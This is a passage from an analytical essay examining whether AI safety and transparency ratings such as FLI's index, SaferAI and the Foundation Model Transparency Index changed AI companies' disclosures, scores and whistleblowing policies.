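xAI's three-word reply to Reuters in December 2025 was "Legacy media lies". Kachwala wrote that it seemed to be automated, in which case nobody at xAI need have read the question, let alone FLI's report. The reply was also aimed at the press and not at the rater. xAI had answered FLI's survey for the same edition, and somebody there had presumably thought the index worth some time. It would be a mistake to use the reply as evidence that xAI rejected its grade, although the company did choose to let a machine insult journalists who asked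 about safety.

Few AI companies have had a good safety grade to promote. FLI has given no overall grade above C+ in its last three editions, and SaferAI's highest score in July 2025 was 35%, which it classed as "weak". Anthropic led both ratings that month and could still have boasted of beating its rivals, but it gave TIME no immediate comment. The FMTI offers better material for advertising. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs would have the clearest motive to use it, because a business that buys AI models may want a supplier that documents them well. There is little evidence of how these companies have used their ranks in marketing, or of whether a high rank has won any of them a customer.

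### Statements and decisions

A press statement records what a company chose to tell the public, and some companies give every outlet the same statement. In December 2025, OpenAI's quotations in Euronews, Reuters and the Independent overlapped so closely that they must have come from one prepared text. OpenAI could have sent that text whether or not its safety staff had read the report or discussed FLI's criticisms.

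A company's silence is no better a guide to what it will do next. Meta gave Reuters no comment in December 2025, but by July 2026 it had answered FLI's survey and published a more detailed safety framework. Google's later conduct was more consistent with its public defence of Gemini. Torney, in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, cites a New York Times report from August 2026 that Google had switched the chatbot on by default for many school accounts. A company that took the "High Risk" rating seriously would probably have been more cautious. Torney leads AI assessments at the institute behind the rating, so he has an interest in presenting the decision as a mistake, but the report that Google made it comes from the Times.

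Google's September 2025 statement about Gemini is the most informative, because Google connected a change to its product with problems that a rater had found. But Google did not describe the new safeguards in the published accounts of its reply. It may also have been about to fix the same problems after its own tests, and a company under criticism has a reason to present itself as responsive.

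## What companies disclose while they are being rated

Some companies publish facts about their models for the first time while a rater is scoring them. These disclosures are better evidence of a rating's influence than press statements, because the rater can record what was public before it asked and what became public afterwards. The FMTI has the most detailed record of such disclosures. Its team has let companies respond to draft scores in all three editions, and since 2024 companies have been able to earn points by releasing new information.

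### From first report to final score

The 2025 edition took about a year. The team designed the 100 indicators between January and March, asked outside reviewers for comments, and contacted companies in late April. The seven that agreed to take part had four to six weeks to write their reports. The team itself wrote the reports for the other six companies it scored, using company websites, model cards, research papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched the same kinds of sources.

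Experts can miss a lot of public information when they search. Wan and colleagues report that, for an average company, the agent found relevant information the researchers had overlooked on 13 indicators, and missed information they had found on eight. A fact that seems new when a company mentions it may therefore have been public for months.

Two team members then scored each company on each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. This suggests that the rules were fairly clear, but it doesn't show that someone outside the team would have given the same scores. The response phase followed in August and September. The team gave companies a justification for every draft score, and later sent them the finished reports for a final check.

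Companies had a much smaller role in 2023. The team scored them using public information, then gave them two weeks to contest the scores. A company could argue that the team had missed or misread a public document, but it had no opportunity to disclose anything further.

In 2024 the team kept the same 100 indicators but asked the companies to supply the information. It wanted more complete and less ambiguous answers, and to let companies add facts that were not yet public. That February, while companies were preparing their reports, the team also published a general proposal for such reports, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024). Its sample report combined entries from nine developers because most major developers gave no information on over half of the indicators. The 14 companies that sent reports discussed the draft scores with the team for several weeks and approved the final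 versions before publication.

Companies have influenced the index as well. Partly because of these discussions, Wan and colleagues narrowed some questions for 2025, for instance by asking about a company's five largest data sources rather than all of them. They also gave a point to a company that lacked a figure, such as its energy use, but named the supplier that had it. If a contract prohibited disclosure, a company could generally earn the point by being clear about the contract. So a point in 2025 doesn't always mean that the public learned the information asked for.

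### New information in 2024

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* distinguishes information that was already public when the rating process began from information that companies released during it. The 14 companies released 233 pieces of new information, covering an average of 16.6 indicators per company. These disclosures raised the mean score by 14.2 points, about a quarter of the final mean of 57.93.

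The number of points is lower because roughly one new piece of information in seven earned no points. For example, when asked who had created its training data, AI21 Labs replied that most people on the internet are wealthy, younger and male and come from industrialised countries. AI21 Labs had not published this before, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about the company's data.

About half of the points for AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer came from newly disclosed information. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2. Aleph Alpha stated that it employed all the people who prepared its training data, and that they worked in Germany under German labour law. Writer disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, which used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and caused 207 tonnes of carbon emissions.

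Writer's figures also contain an apparent error. Running 1,024 chips for 74 days is about 1.8 million chip-hours, but the published total is 910,000. At least one of these figures must be wrong, unless the chips were idle half the time. The discrepancy matters little by itself, but it shows that a company can disclose a precise number, and a rater can publish it, without anyone confirming it.

The largest group of new disclosures concerned the people who prepare training data, and many of these disclosures were simple. Several companies earned points by clarifying that they had not used outside workers for this. Of the companies that disclosed using outside workers, only Stability AI said what it paid them. Six companies also disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models.

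Most of this information probably would not have become public that spring without the index, since much of it appeared in reports that companies wrote to answer the index's questions. AI21 Labs is an especially strong example because the team had already rated Jurassic-2 in October 2023, so the company was not just publishing the usual documents for a new model. But a request from the team was not enough by itself. The team also rated OpenAI on the same model, GPT-4, in both editions, and OpenAI's only new disclosure was a clarification about its ability to detect text that the model had written.

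Customers may explain part of the difference. Some companies told the team they took part because customers had asked for transparency about their products. Others said they already told customers more than they could tell the public. For these companies, the index may have given a wider audience information that some customers would have received anyway.

Companies that withheld information cited legal risk, trade secrets, not having the information, or needing lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to approve its release. One more point on a rating could conceivably persuade a company to seek those approvals, but it is less likely to outweigh the risk of a copyright suit. Disclosure about training data stayed low in 2024 even as companies released information on other subjects.

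### What changed after the 2025 draft scores

The 2025 figures cover a shorter period, the response phase between the draft and final scores. Wan and colleagues report that companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points, and finished with 66.

The average rise of 9.71 points is 24% of the final mean score of 40.69, but the two averages probably cover different companies. Scores are whole numbers, and whole-number changes for 13 companies can't average 9.71. A total rise of 68 points across seven companies gives that average, and seven companies wrote their own reports. Those seven had a mean final score of 54.1, so the response phase probably accounts for about 18% of their points.

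Even 18% would overestimate the new information, because the rise combines three kinds of change. A company may clarify a disclosure by explaining what an existing statement means, correct the record by pointing to a public document that the raters missed or misread, or make a new disclosure by releasing a fact that outsiders could not have known. All three can raise a score by the same amount, but only new disclosures add to what the public can find out.

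Suppose a company's score rises from 40 to 50 after it sees the draft. It earns six of the ten points by sending links to old documents, two by rewording vague answers and two by revealing how much energy it used. Only the last two points reflect new information that the company disclosed because of the index. The other eight make the score more accurate. A correction may still help readers, who can now find the document, but it doesn't mean the company has become willing to publish more.

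Wan and colleagues do not divide the 2025 changes in this way. They add that a few scores changed because the team applied its rules more consistently, not because a company replied. The 2024 count of new information is therefore better evidence of influence, although it covers the whole process and not only the period after the drafts. The 2025 figure could also be too low as a measure of the index's effect, because it leaves out any new facts in companies' first reports.

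An update may contain no information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic gave the same statement that the information was proprietary. The team had written Anthropic's report, so the company presumably added these statements when it saw the draft. If the team counted them as updates, they would have raised the average of 18.9. Google gave more informative refusals, explaining, for example, that figures on computing power could help competitors work out how it builds its models, especially when combined with details of the models' design.

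Anthropic's result also shows that a company could do fairly well without writing a report. It finished with 46 points, more than four of the seven companies that had written one. (Wan and colleagues give 43 in one passage, but only 46 fits their overall mean.)

### Protecting model weights

The FMTI team's most specific claim of influence in 2025 concerns the protection of model weights against theft. For their study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues had searched for what companies published on this subject up to the end of 2024, and reported that 11 of 16 scored zero. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies disclosed measures to prevent the theft or unauthorised release of their weights. They attribute the better result to the index, which they say "led to some companies making new disclosures".

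The starting figure should be ten companies at zero, not 11, because the detailed scores of Wang and colleagues give Palantir full marks for weight security. A larger problem is that the two studies covered different companies. The White House signatories included Adobe, Salesforce and other firms that are not mainly developers of large models, and Wang and colleagues thought the commitment on weights made little sense for some signatories. All 13 companies in the index develop large models.

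Only six companies appear in both studies. Wang and colleagues gave up to three points for weight security: one for cybersecurity practices, one for a programme to detect threats from insiders, and one for giving access only to staff who need it. The index has one point for disclosing protective measures. Wan and colleagues do not list the eight companies that earned it, but readers can identify them from the scores for each topic.

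| Company | Weight-security points at the end of 2024 (out of 3) | Disclosed protective measures in the 2025 FMTI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2 | Yes |
| Amazon | 1 | Yes |
| Google | 1 | Yes |
| IBM | 0 | Yes |
| Meta | 0 | No |

Four of these six companies had already published something by the end of 2024, and five had done so in the 2025 index. Only IBM went from scoring no points to disclosing something. Most of the apparent improvement, from six of 16 companies to eight of 13, therefore comes from the choice of which companies to rate.

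The other three companies that disclosed measures in 2025 were AI21 Labs, Mistral and Writer, which Wang and colleagues had not studied. Mistral did not send the index a report, so the index team probably found its measures in already public material. AI21 Labs and Writer sent reports and may have disclosed their measures for the first time, but nobody has published a comparable earlier score for either company. The four companies that already had points could also have added details that neither scoring system can show.

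The studies also gathered information differently. Wang and colleagues relied on searches, whereas the index's team asked companies directly and let them respond. If Wang and colleagues missed a security policy published in 2024 and the company later pointed it out to the index's team, the policy would look like a new disclosure in a comparison of the two studies, even though the company had only corrected an omission.

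European regulation is another possible cause. Seven of the eight companies that disclosed measures had fully signed the EU's Code of Practice. None of the five that disclosed no measures had fully signed it, though xAI had signed part. Wan and colleagues think the code appeared too late to affect how much companies disclosed. They may be right, since it came out midway through the process, after companies had written their reports. The pattern could also arise because companies with established security policies are more willing to sign. Even so, the pattern makes it hard to give the index sole credit, especially as companies could revise their answers until September.

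Some companies probably did make new disclosures, most likely IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, but this is little evidence of how well any company protects its models. IBM and AI21 Labs release the weights of the models the index rated, so theft could matter only before release. If a company keeps its weights secret, a description of its defences is useful, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether the defences work or whether staff follow the policy.

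### Disclosures that lapsed

AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) and carbon emissions (200 to 300 tonnes) involved in training Jurassic-2. It gave none of these figures for Jamba 1.6, the model the index rated in 2025. Instead, it wrote that its computing providers had programmes for sustainability and carbon offsets. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data and gave a rounder figure for the number of chips it had used.

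Other companies also became less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia chips of a particular type. For its newer model, it gave the chip type and total hours of use, but not the number of chips. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, although its Llama 2 report had described the kinds of behaviour Meta wanted to prevent.

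The figures these companies disclosed earlier are still public, but they describe old models, and a company has to decide again what to disclose each time it releases a new one. If the index gets a company to disclose something once, that information soon becomes outdated unless the company makes disclosure a habit. AI21 Labs evidently had not done so for energy and computing power, even though the index covered them again.

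Wan and colleagues link the lapses to AI's transition from a research field to a commercial market, where companies have more reason to guard technical details. If they are right, the index may have slowed the decline without stopping it. The lapses don't show whether it did, because nobody knows how much these companies would have disclosed about their new models without an index.

### IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs

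Despite the lapses, Wan and colleagues conclude that an index can improve companies' incentives, citing the performance of AI21 Labs, Writer and especially IBM. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and Writer scored 72. IBM earned points on six indicators where no other company did.

The form of IBM's answers supports the claim better than its score does. In 2025 the team gave companies an example of a good answer for every indicator for the first time, and almost every answer from IBM follows the format of the example. IBM must have written the text for the index, and probably wouldn't have produced the same document otherwise.

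IBM and Writer were the only companies in the index to disclose how much their models cost. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model had cost $10 million, including $4 million to process the data and $2 million for the final training run. Writer put the cost of its models at $7 million to $8 million. Both companies might have told a large customer the same thing in private, but companies seldom have a reason to publish their costs, so the index's request is a plausible reason they published theirs.

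The three companies also had commercial reasons to be open, because their business customers may want to know what data went into a model before they build a product on it. IBM advertises its models to such customers as trustworthy. But commercial motives can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon also focuses on businesses and wrote a report, but scored only 39. The index seems to have given companies that wanted to appear open a convenient way to do so and a list of what to disclose.

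Companies that are already more open are also more likely to volunteer, which affects any comparison between those that took part and those that didn't. In 2025, the seven companies that wrote reports scored 54 on average, and the six that did not scored 25. The process itself probably explains some of this gap, because writing a report lets a company release facts that no search could find. But Wan and colleagues also found a gap on six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something anyone can see, such as downloadable weights or published code. Companies with reports earned 4.6 of these points on average, and the others earned 3.5. Every company earned two of the six, for its terms of use and its log of changes to the model. On the remaining four, the averages were 2.6 and 1.5, so companies with reports earned about 1.7 times as many points as the others, compared with about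 2.2 times as many on the whole index.

The people making these claims also run the index and have an interest in its success. Two of them, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, co-wrote the White House study that supplied the starting figure on model weights. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores. The Stanford centre and institute that house the index partner with Google and with IBM, the company whose progress the team praises most. Wan and colleagues disclose all of this and state that the partnerships did not affect the results. Outsiders can check IBM's score against its published report, but they would need the earlier drafts, or an account from IBM of what it had planned to publish, to tell whether the index caused IBM to disclose more.

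## What changes in scores between editions can show

The raters repeat their work, so an obvious test of influence is whether scores rise from one edition to the next. On the whole they haven't. FLI's average fell between its last two editions, and the FMTI's average in 2025 was close to its level in 2023. But these trends are weak evidence in either direction, because a score can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the company. Roughly:

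change in score = change in practice + change in disclosure + change in the instrument + change in the judges

The instrument is the rater's method, which consists of the indicators, the documents that count, how the rater collects information and which model it examines. "Judges" covers who does the scoring and how strict they are. The sum is only approximate because the parts interact. For example, a new precaution adds nothing to a score until the rater learns of it.

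If a score rises by ten points and six of them come from an easier scoring method, the company's own changes account for the other four. The rating may have led to all, some or none of those changes. A stricter method can also lower a company's score even when the company has improved.

### FLI's falling average

FLI graded eight companies in both December 2025 and July 2026. The last column of the table gives the estimated change in each company's average across the five domains other than current harms.

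| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Change without current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | about −0.1 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | about −0.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | about −0.1 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | about −0.6 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | about −0.5 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | about +0.4 |
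| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | about −0.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | about −0.2 |
| Average | 1.56 | 1.39 | −0.16 | about −0.2 |

Seven companies' scores fell and only Meta's rose. The fall in the average came entirely from xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, because Meta's gain offset the losses of the other four companies.

The two indicators that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) added in July, on safety incidents and military use of AI, do not explain the lower average, although FLI's experts criticised several companies over safety incidents and Anthropic over its military work. Both indicators belong to the current-harms domain, and FLI kept the other 35 indicators, so leaving out that domain removes the effect of the new ones. For July, FLI gives only letter grades by domain, but each letter corresponds to a range of scores. A C, for instance, means at least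 2.0 and less than 2.3. Subtracting the possible current-harms scores from the overall scores leaves an average of between 1.31 and 1.39 for the other five domains, compared with 1.56 in December. The average therefore fell at least as much without the new indicators as with them. In current harms, four companies' grades rose and two fell.

The new indicators may have hidden some of Meta's improvement. Meta's current-harms grade dropped from D+ to D-, and one expert cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Its average across the other five domains rose from 1.05 to about 1.4. Its move from sixth to fourth place is much weaker evidence of improvement. Meta would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because the scores of the companies just above it had fallen.

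The effect of changes in the panel is harder to separate out. Six of the eight experts from December stayed and one new expert joined. The average grades from those six would show how much the turnover mattered, but FLI keeps individual grades confidential. The six could also have become stricter. In July, FLI named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment and listed its broad testing as a sign of progress, but OpenAI's grade in that domain fell from B to C+. Experts may reasonably expect more of a company as its models become more dangerous, in which case its grade will fall if its precautions stay the same.

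DeepSeek's governance grade fell from D to F, although FLI had found no published whistleblowing policy in either edition. In July, the experts disagreed about how to judge so little evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. A change in how the panel treated missing evidence could have lowered the grade without any change at DeepSeek.

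xAI's governance grade also fell from D to F, but it had stopped answering the survey. In December, the Future of Life Institute had used xAI's answers to describe who oversaw whistleblowing, how independent the investigations were and how the company protected confidentiality. xAI may have kept all these arrangements and simply stopped telling FLI about them. For Z.ai, a change in practice is more plausible. FLI praised its outside testing in December, but in July Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before release. Its risk-assessment grade fell from D+ to F. Even so, the answers may describe different models.

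### When a letter changes and little else does

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) awards the highest letter grade whose value a score reaches, and the value of a C+ is 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far, but it kept its C, though a further drop of 0.02 would have lowered its grade too. If FLI had rounded to the nearest letter grade instead, OpenAI would have kept its C+, and Anthropic would have had a B- in both editions. FLI's report lists OpenAI's grade as a C in its tables but a C+ in the text beneath them. FLI's website describes a coarser scale without pluses or minuses, on which OpenAI would have received a C both times.

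A single expert could cause a change of 0.03. Not every expert grades every domain, and in December FLI required at least three grades per domain. If one of three experts grades a company a full letter lower in one domain, its overall score falls by about 0.06, and if one of seven does, it falls by about 0.02. OpenAI was downgraded, but the downgrade is almost no evidence about its conduct.

An F covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7, so a company can improve considerably and keep the same grade. Meta, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all received an F for existential safety in both editions. FLI's experts noted in July that Meta had started to engage with the most serious risks, but its score stayed in the F range.

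OpenAI's C+ in December was a rise. According to TIME, FLI had given it a C in July 2025, Google DeepMind a C-, Anthropic a C+, and xAI and Meta a D each. FLI also changed its method between those editions. It replaced two tests of how well models resist attack, because nobody could repeat them on newer models, and enlarged the panel from six experts to eight. It also added three indicators for voluntary commitments, one of which gives credit for endorsing FLI's own statement on superintelligence. A company's score could therefore depend partly on whether it agreed with FLI.

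### SaferAI's change of method

SaferAI's scores appear to show much more improvement among the lowest-rated companies. xAI's score rose from 0% in October 2024 to 18% in July 2025, and Meta's rose from 14% to 22%, while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores fell.

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | above 35% | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | – | 33% | 33% |
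| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | above 20% | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |

SaferAI changed its method between the first two columns, narrowing its scope to safety frameworks and making its scoring more detailed. The narrower scope would tend to lower the scores of companies with a lot of published research, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it could not lower xAI's score, which was already zero. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, so some of its rise reflects a real change in what it disclosed. But xAI had promised a framework at the 2024 Seoul summit, and it might have published the same text even if SaferAI had not given it a zero.

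Stelling and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because they used the same method to rescore xAI and Google DeepMind after the two companies revised their frameworks. xAI's score fell by two points after it replaced several firm commitments with wording such as "may". Anthropic and Meta also lost a point each, although Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having revised their frameworks. It therefore seems that a score can drift by a point when nothing has changed at the company, perhaps because the researchers kept checking their scores for consistency. xAI's fall is only twice as large and would be hard to distinguish from this drift without the researchers' notes on which commitments had weakened.

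Google DeepMind's score stayed at 20% even though the text changed. Stelling and colleagues lowered its marks on several criteria, for example because it no longer named the internal councils that review risks. But it had also added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. Such gains may have offset the losses, and the total shows neither.

FLI reports that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026 but doesn't give the scores. That month, FLI's experts graded the same frameworks using SaferAI's indicators, and their grades are another reason not to treat a rise as progress. Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B-, even though the company had dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. One expert wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Alibaba Cloud's grade rose from F to D-. It still had no framework, but experts gave it credit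 for having a safety team.

A company's score can differ more between two ratings than between two editions of the same rating. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Meta 22%, while AI Lab Watch (2025) gave it 5%. That 17-point gap is about twice Meta's gain in SaferAI's rating since October 2024. AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. It updates its scores from time to time rather than publishing editions, so it offers no comparable series.

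### The transparency index's rise and fall

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, so a change in indicators can't explain the rise. The main change in 2024 was that companies supplied the information themselves. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the 21-point rise to new information that companies released in their reports. The rest could come from old documents that companies pointed out, newer models, or the different set of companies.

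For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators, derived 36 from old ones by editing, splitting or merging them, and wrote 55 new ones. Some indicators became much stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. It also had to publish the code and prompts to earn a point for a test that outsiders can reproduce. A company that disclosed the same kind of information in both years could therefore have lost points.

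The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index and averaged about 21 points. The nine companies that had also taken part in 2024 averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the 17-point fall. But five companies left after 2024, so the 2024 average of 58 covers a different group from the nine that averaged 49.

Wan and colleagues list six companies whose individual scores fell.

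| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Wrote its own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |

All six companies had written reports in 2024. Mistral and Anthropic did not in 2025, so the team had to search for their information. This could explain a good part of Mistral's fall in score, since a search can't find facts a company has never published. It can't explain the falls at the other four. Meta's is the most likely to reflect a real decline in openness, because Meta had stopped publishing some of the information it gave about earlier models, such as a technical report. For stricter indicators alone to explain Meta's fall, they would also have had to lower its score far more than Google's or Amazon's.

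Amazon's fall is too small to interpret. On average, the team's two scorers at first disagreed on about 11 of a company's 100 indicators in 2025 and about 15 in 2024. If they had settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, a company's score would typically have varied by about two points in either year.

Comparing the nine returning companies on the nine unchanged indicators would remove the effects of new companies and new questions, but not the effect of the change in how the team collected information about Anthropic and Mistral. Nine yes-or-no indicators are also too few to describe a company's transparency.

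### Why the worst scorers tend to rise

If the companies a rater criticised most go on to improve most, that does not by itself show that the rating had an effect, because regression to the mean can produce the same pattern. A score depends partly on the company's lasting qualities and partly on chance, such as which documents the researchers found and which experts graded that edition. A company that comes last probably had both poor practices and some bad luck. It is unlikely to be as unlucky next time, so its score tends to rise even if the company changes nothing. The top company's score tends to fall for the same reason.

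If the overall average and the spread of scores stay the same, the expected size of the effect is simple to calculate:

expected next score = average + r × (current score − average)

The correlation between companies' scores in the two editions would be 1 if chance played no part and the method stayed the same. Suppose it is 0.8. Alibaba Cloud came last in December 2025 with 0.98, when the average was 1.56. Its expected score in the next edition would be 1.56 + 0.8 × (0.98 − 1.56), or about 1.10, a gain of 0.12 points without the company changing anything. A change of method lowers the correlation and makes this effect larger, because a company that did badly under the old questions may do less badly under new ones.

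SaferAI's scores between 2024 and 2025 fit this pattern, with low scorers rising and high scorers falling. So do some of the FMTI's. Amazon had the lowest score in 2023, at 12, and gained 29 points in 2024, while OpenAI went from 48 to 49. Chance can't explain all of this, because xAI's zero in the SaferAI rating reflected how little it had published, and Amazon began writing its own report in 2024. Low scorers also have more easy points left to earn, and they may care more about a bad result. Scores alone can't separate these explanations, but comparing the low scorers with equally weak companies that nobody rated could help.

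In FLI's latest results, the top three companies' scores barely moved, while four of the five below them fell. Regression to the mean cannot explain this decline, because it tends to lower high scores and raise low ones. That makes the falls at low-scoring xAI and DeepSeek slightly more striking.

### What the trends rule out

The trends make it harder to claim that companies have improved greatly across the board. If all eight companies had improved enough between December 2025 and July 2026 to gain half a point on FLI's scale, stricter judging and reduced disclosure would have had to lower scores by about two-thirds of a point on average to produce the observed fall. The new indicators can't have done this, since the average also fell without them, and six of the seven experts who graded in July had also graded in December. Judging could have become that much stricter, but anyone who claims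 a general improvement would need evidence that it did.

FMTI scores show less about how much companies changed, because the index's questions changed so much. The average of 40.69 in 2025 doesn't prove that companies were about as transparent as in 2023, but it doesn't support the idea that most had become much more open. Individual companies could still have improved. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025, despite the stricter indicators.

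These limits apply to improvement, not to the ratings' influence, because the ratings may have slowed a decline. The averages cannot show whether they did, because they include only rated companies and so allow no comparison with unrated ones.

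## Policy changes that followed criticism

In process tracing, the investigator works out what evidence each possible cause of a change would have left and then looks for it. Some evidence can only rule a cause out. For example, a rating from July can't have caused a policy from May. Other evidence points towards a particular cause, such as an unusual phrase in a company's new policy that also appears in a statute, which suggests that its lawyers were probably working from the statute. An internal e-mail explaining the decision would be stronger evidence, but outsiders rarely see one. The same five questions apply to each case below. Did the criticism come before the change? Does the change match what the rater asked for? What else was pushing the company towards the same change? Has anyone inside the company credited the rating? Did the company change its practice as well as its written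 policy?

### Whistleblowing policies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, two months before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) first rated any company, so FLI's ratings cannot have prompted it. The scandal over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements is enough to explain the policy. FLI says OpenAI published it only after media reports about these highly restrictive agreements, which bar former employees from criticising the company. The Information dates the scandal to May 2024, when it emerged that departing staff had to sign them to keep shares they had already earned. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that insiders warned in July that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied this and published the policy a few months later.

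Anthropic's case is harder to interpret. On 17 July 2025, FLI advised it to publish a full whistleblowing policy "to match OpenAI's transparency standard". Later that month the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin to support people who report dangers at AI companies, began a public campaign for the same change. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) named Anthropic among the companies that had published no whistleblowing policy. AIWI is also a kind of rater, since it places each company on a scale of transparency levels.

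In its next survey, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked companies with private whistleblowing policies why they kept them private (FLI, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Anthropic responded that it planned to share more publicly "in the near future" (FLI, *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, 2025). It published a policy that December.

Anthropic published only part of the whistleblowing policy that FLI had asked to see in full. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the published part covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's main safety framework. Anthropic has kept its policies on other misconduct private. Staff can report a breach anonymously through an outside system. The report goes to the executive in charge of the RSP, or to Anthropic's president if it concerns that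 executive.

Anthropic had a regulatory reason to publish its whistleblower policy, as FLI and AIWI wanted. In late September, California's governor had signed SB 53, which from 1 January 2026 required large developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks. The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed, encourages companies to make their whistleblower policies readily available to workers, for example by publishing them on a website. AIWI wrote that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal, which is true only in the sense that no law obliged Anthropic to publish.

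The two groups' influence is also hard to separate. AIWI supported FLI's research on whistleblowing, and AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, cites FLI's index as evidence that companies were keeping their policies private. Anthropic's promise to monitor how its policy works, through internal and external reviews, fits AIWI's campaign particularly well, because AIWI had asked companies to measure how effective their systems were and publish the results. But international guidelines on whistleblowing recommend this too, so Anthropic could have got the idea elsewhere.

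Neither AIWI nor Transformer quotes anyone at Anthropic on why it published the policy. The survey answer is the best evidence for FLI's influence, because it shows that Anthropic had a plan by November and told FLI about it. It doesn't show whether Anthropic made the plan because of FLI's advice, and Anthropic may have mentioned the plan only because FLI asked.

OpenAI's next revision appears to be a clearer success. AIWI had assessed the 2024 policy with a group of legal experts and sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced the three-page policy with a 13-page one. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations as significantly or partly addressed, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI had complained that the old policy promised no communication. OpenAI now promises to acknowledge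 a report within two business days, give an update within 30 days, and check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases.

But OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the findings arrived. AIWI published this even though it weakens AIWI's claim to have influenced the change. OpenAI (2026) announced the new policy without crediting any outside group. SB 53, which the policy links to, had taken effect less than two weeks earlier. The law can't explain the whole policy, because AIWI found that the policy omits some of SB 53's requirements, such as monthly updates to whistleblowers, and includes retaliation checks that AIWI does not list among those requirements. Some of the policy's details could have come from AIWI, but only OpenAI's draft from before it received the findings would show which ones.

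One improvement AIWI praises in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is that it treats AI safety concerns as a distinct category. This change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) already listed AI safety among the matters staff could report, alongside fraud and privacy. The 2026 policy gives it a section of its own.

In July 2025, FLI gave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI the same advice it gave Anthropic. A year later, none of the three had published a full policy. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

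Meta told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it was developing new procedures for reporting AI risks. FLI describes them as covering any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is the same wording used in SB 53. Meta's lawyers evidently worked from the law, and there is no comparable evidence that FLI's advice influenced the procedures.

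Published policies were also not reliably better than unpublished ones. In July 2026, FLI scored the policies on 29 items, using survey answers where the text was private. Google's unpublished policy averaged 5.6 out of 10, between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4. All three scored zero on every item about checking that the system works, although Anthropic had promised monitoring. It is unknown whether employees at these companies are now safer when they report a danger.

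### The safety frameworks of xAI and Meta

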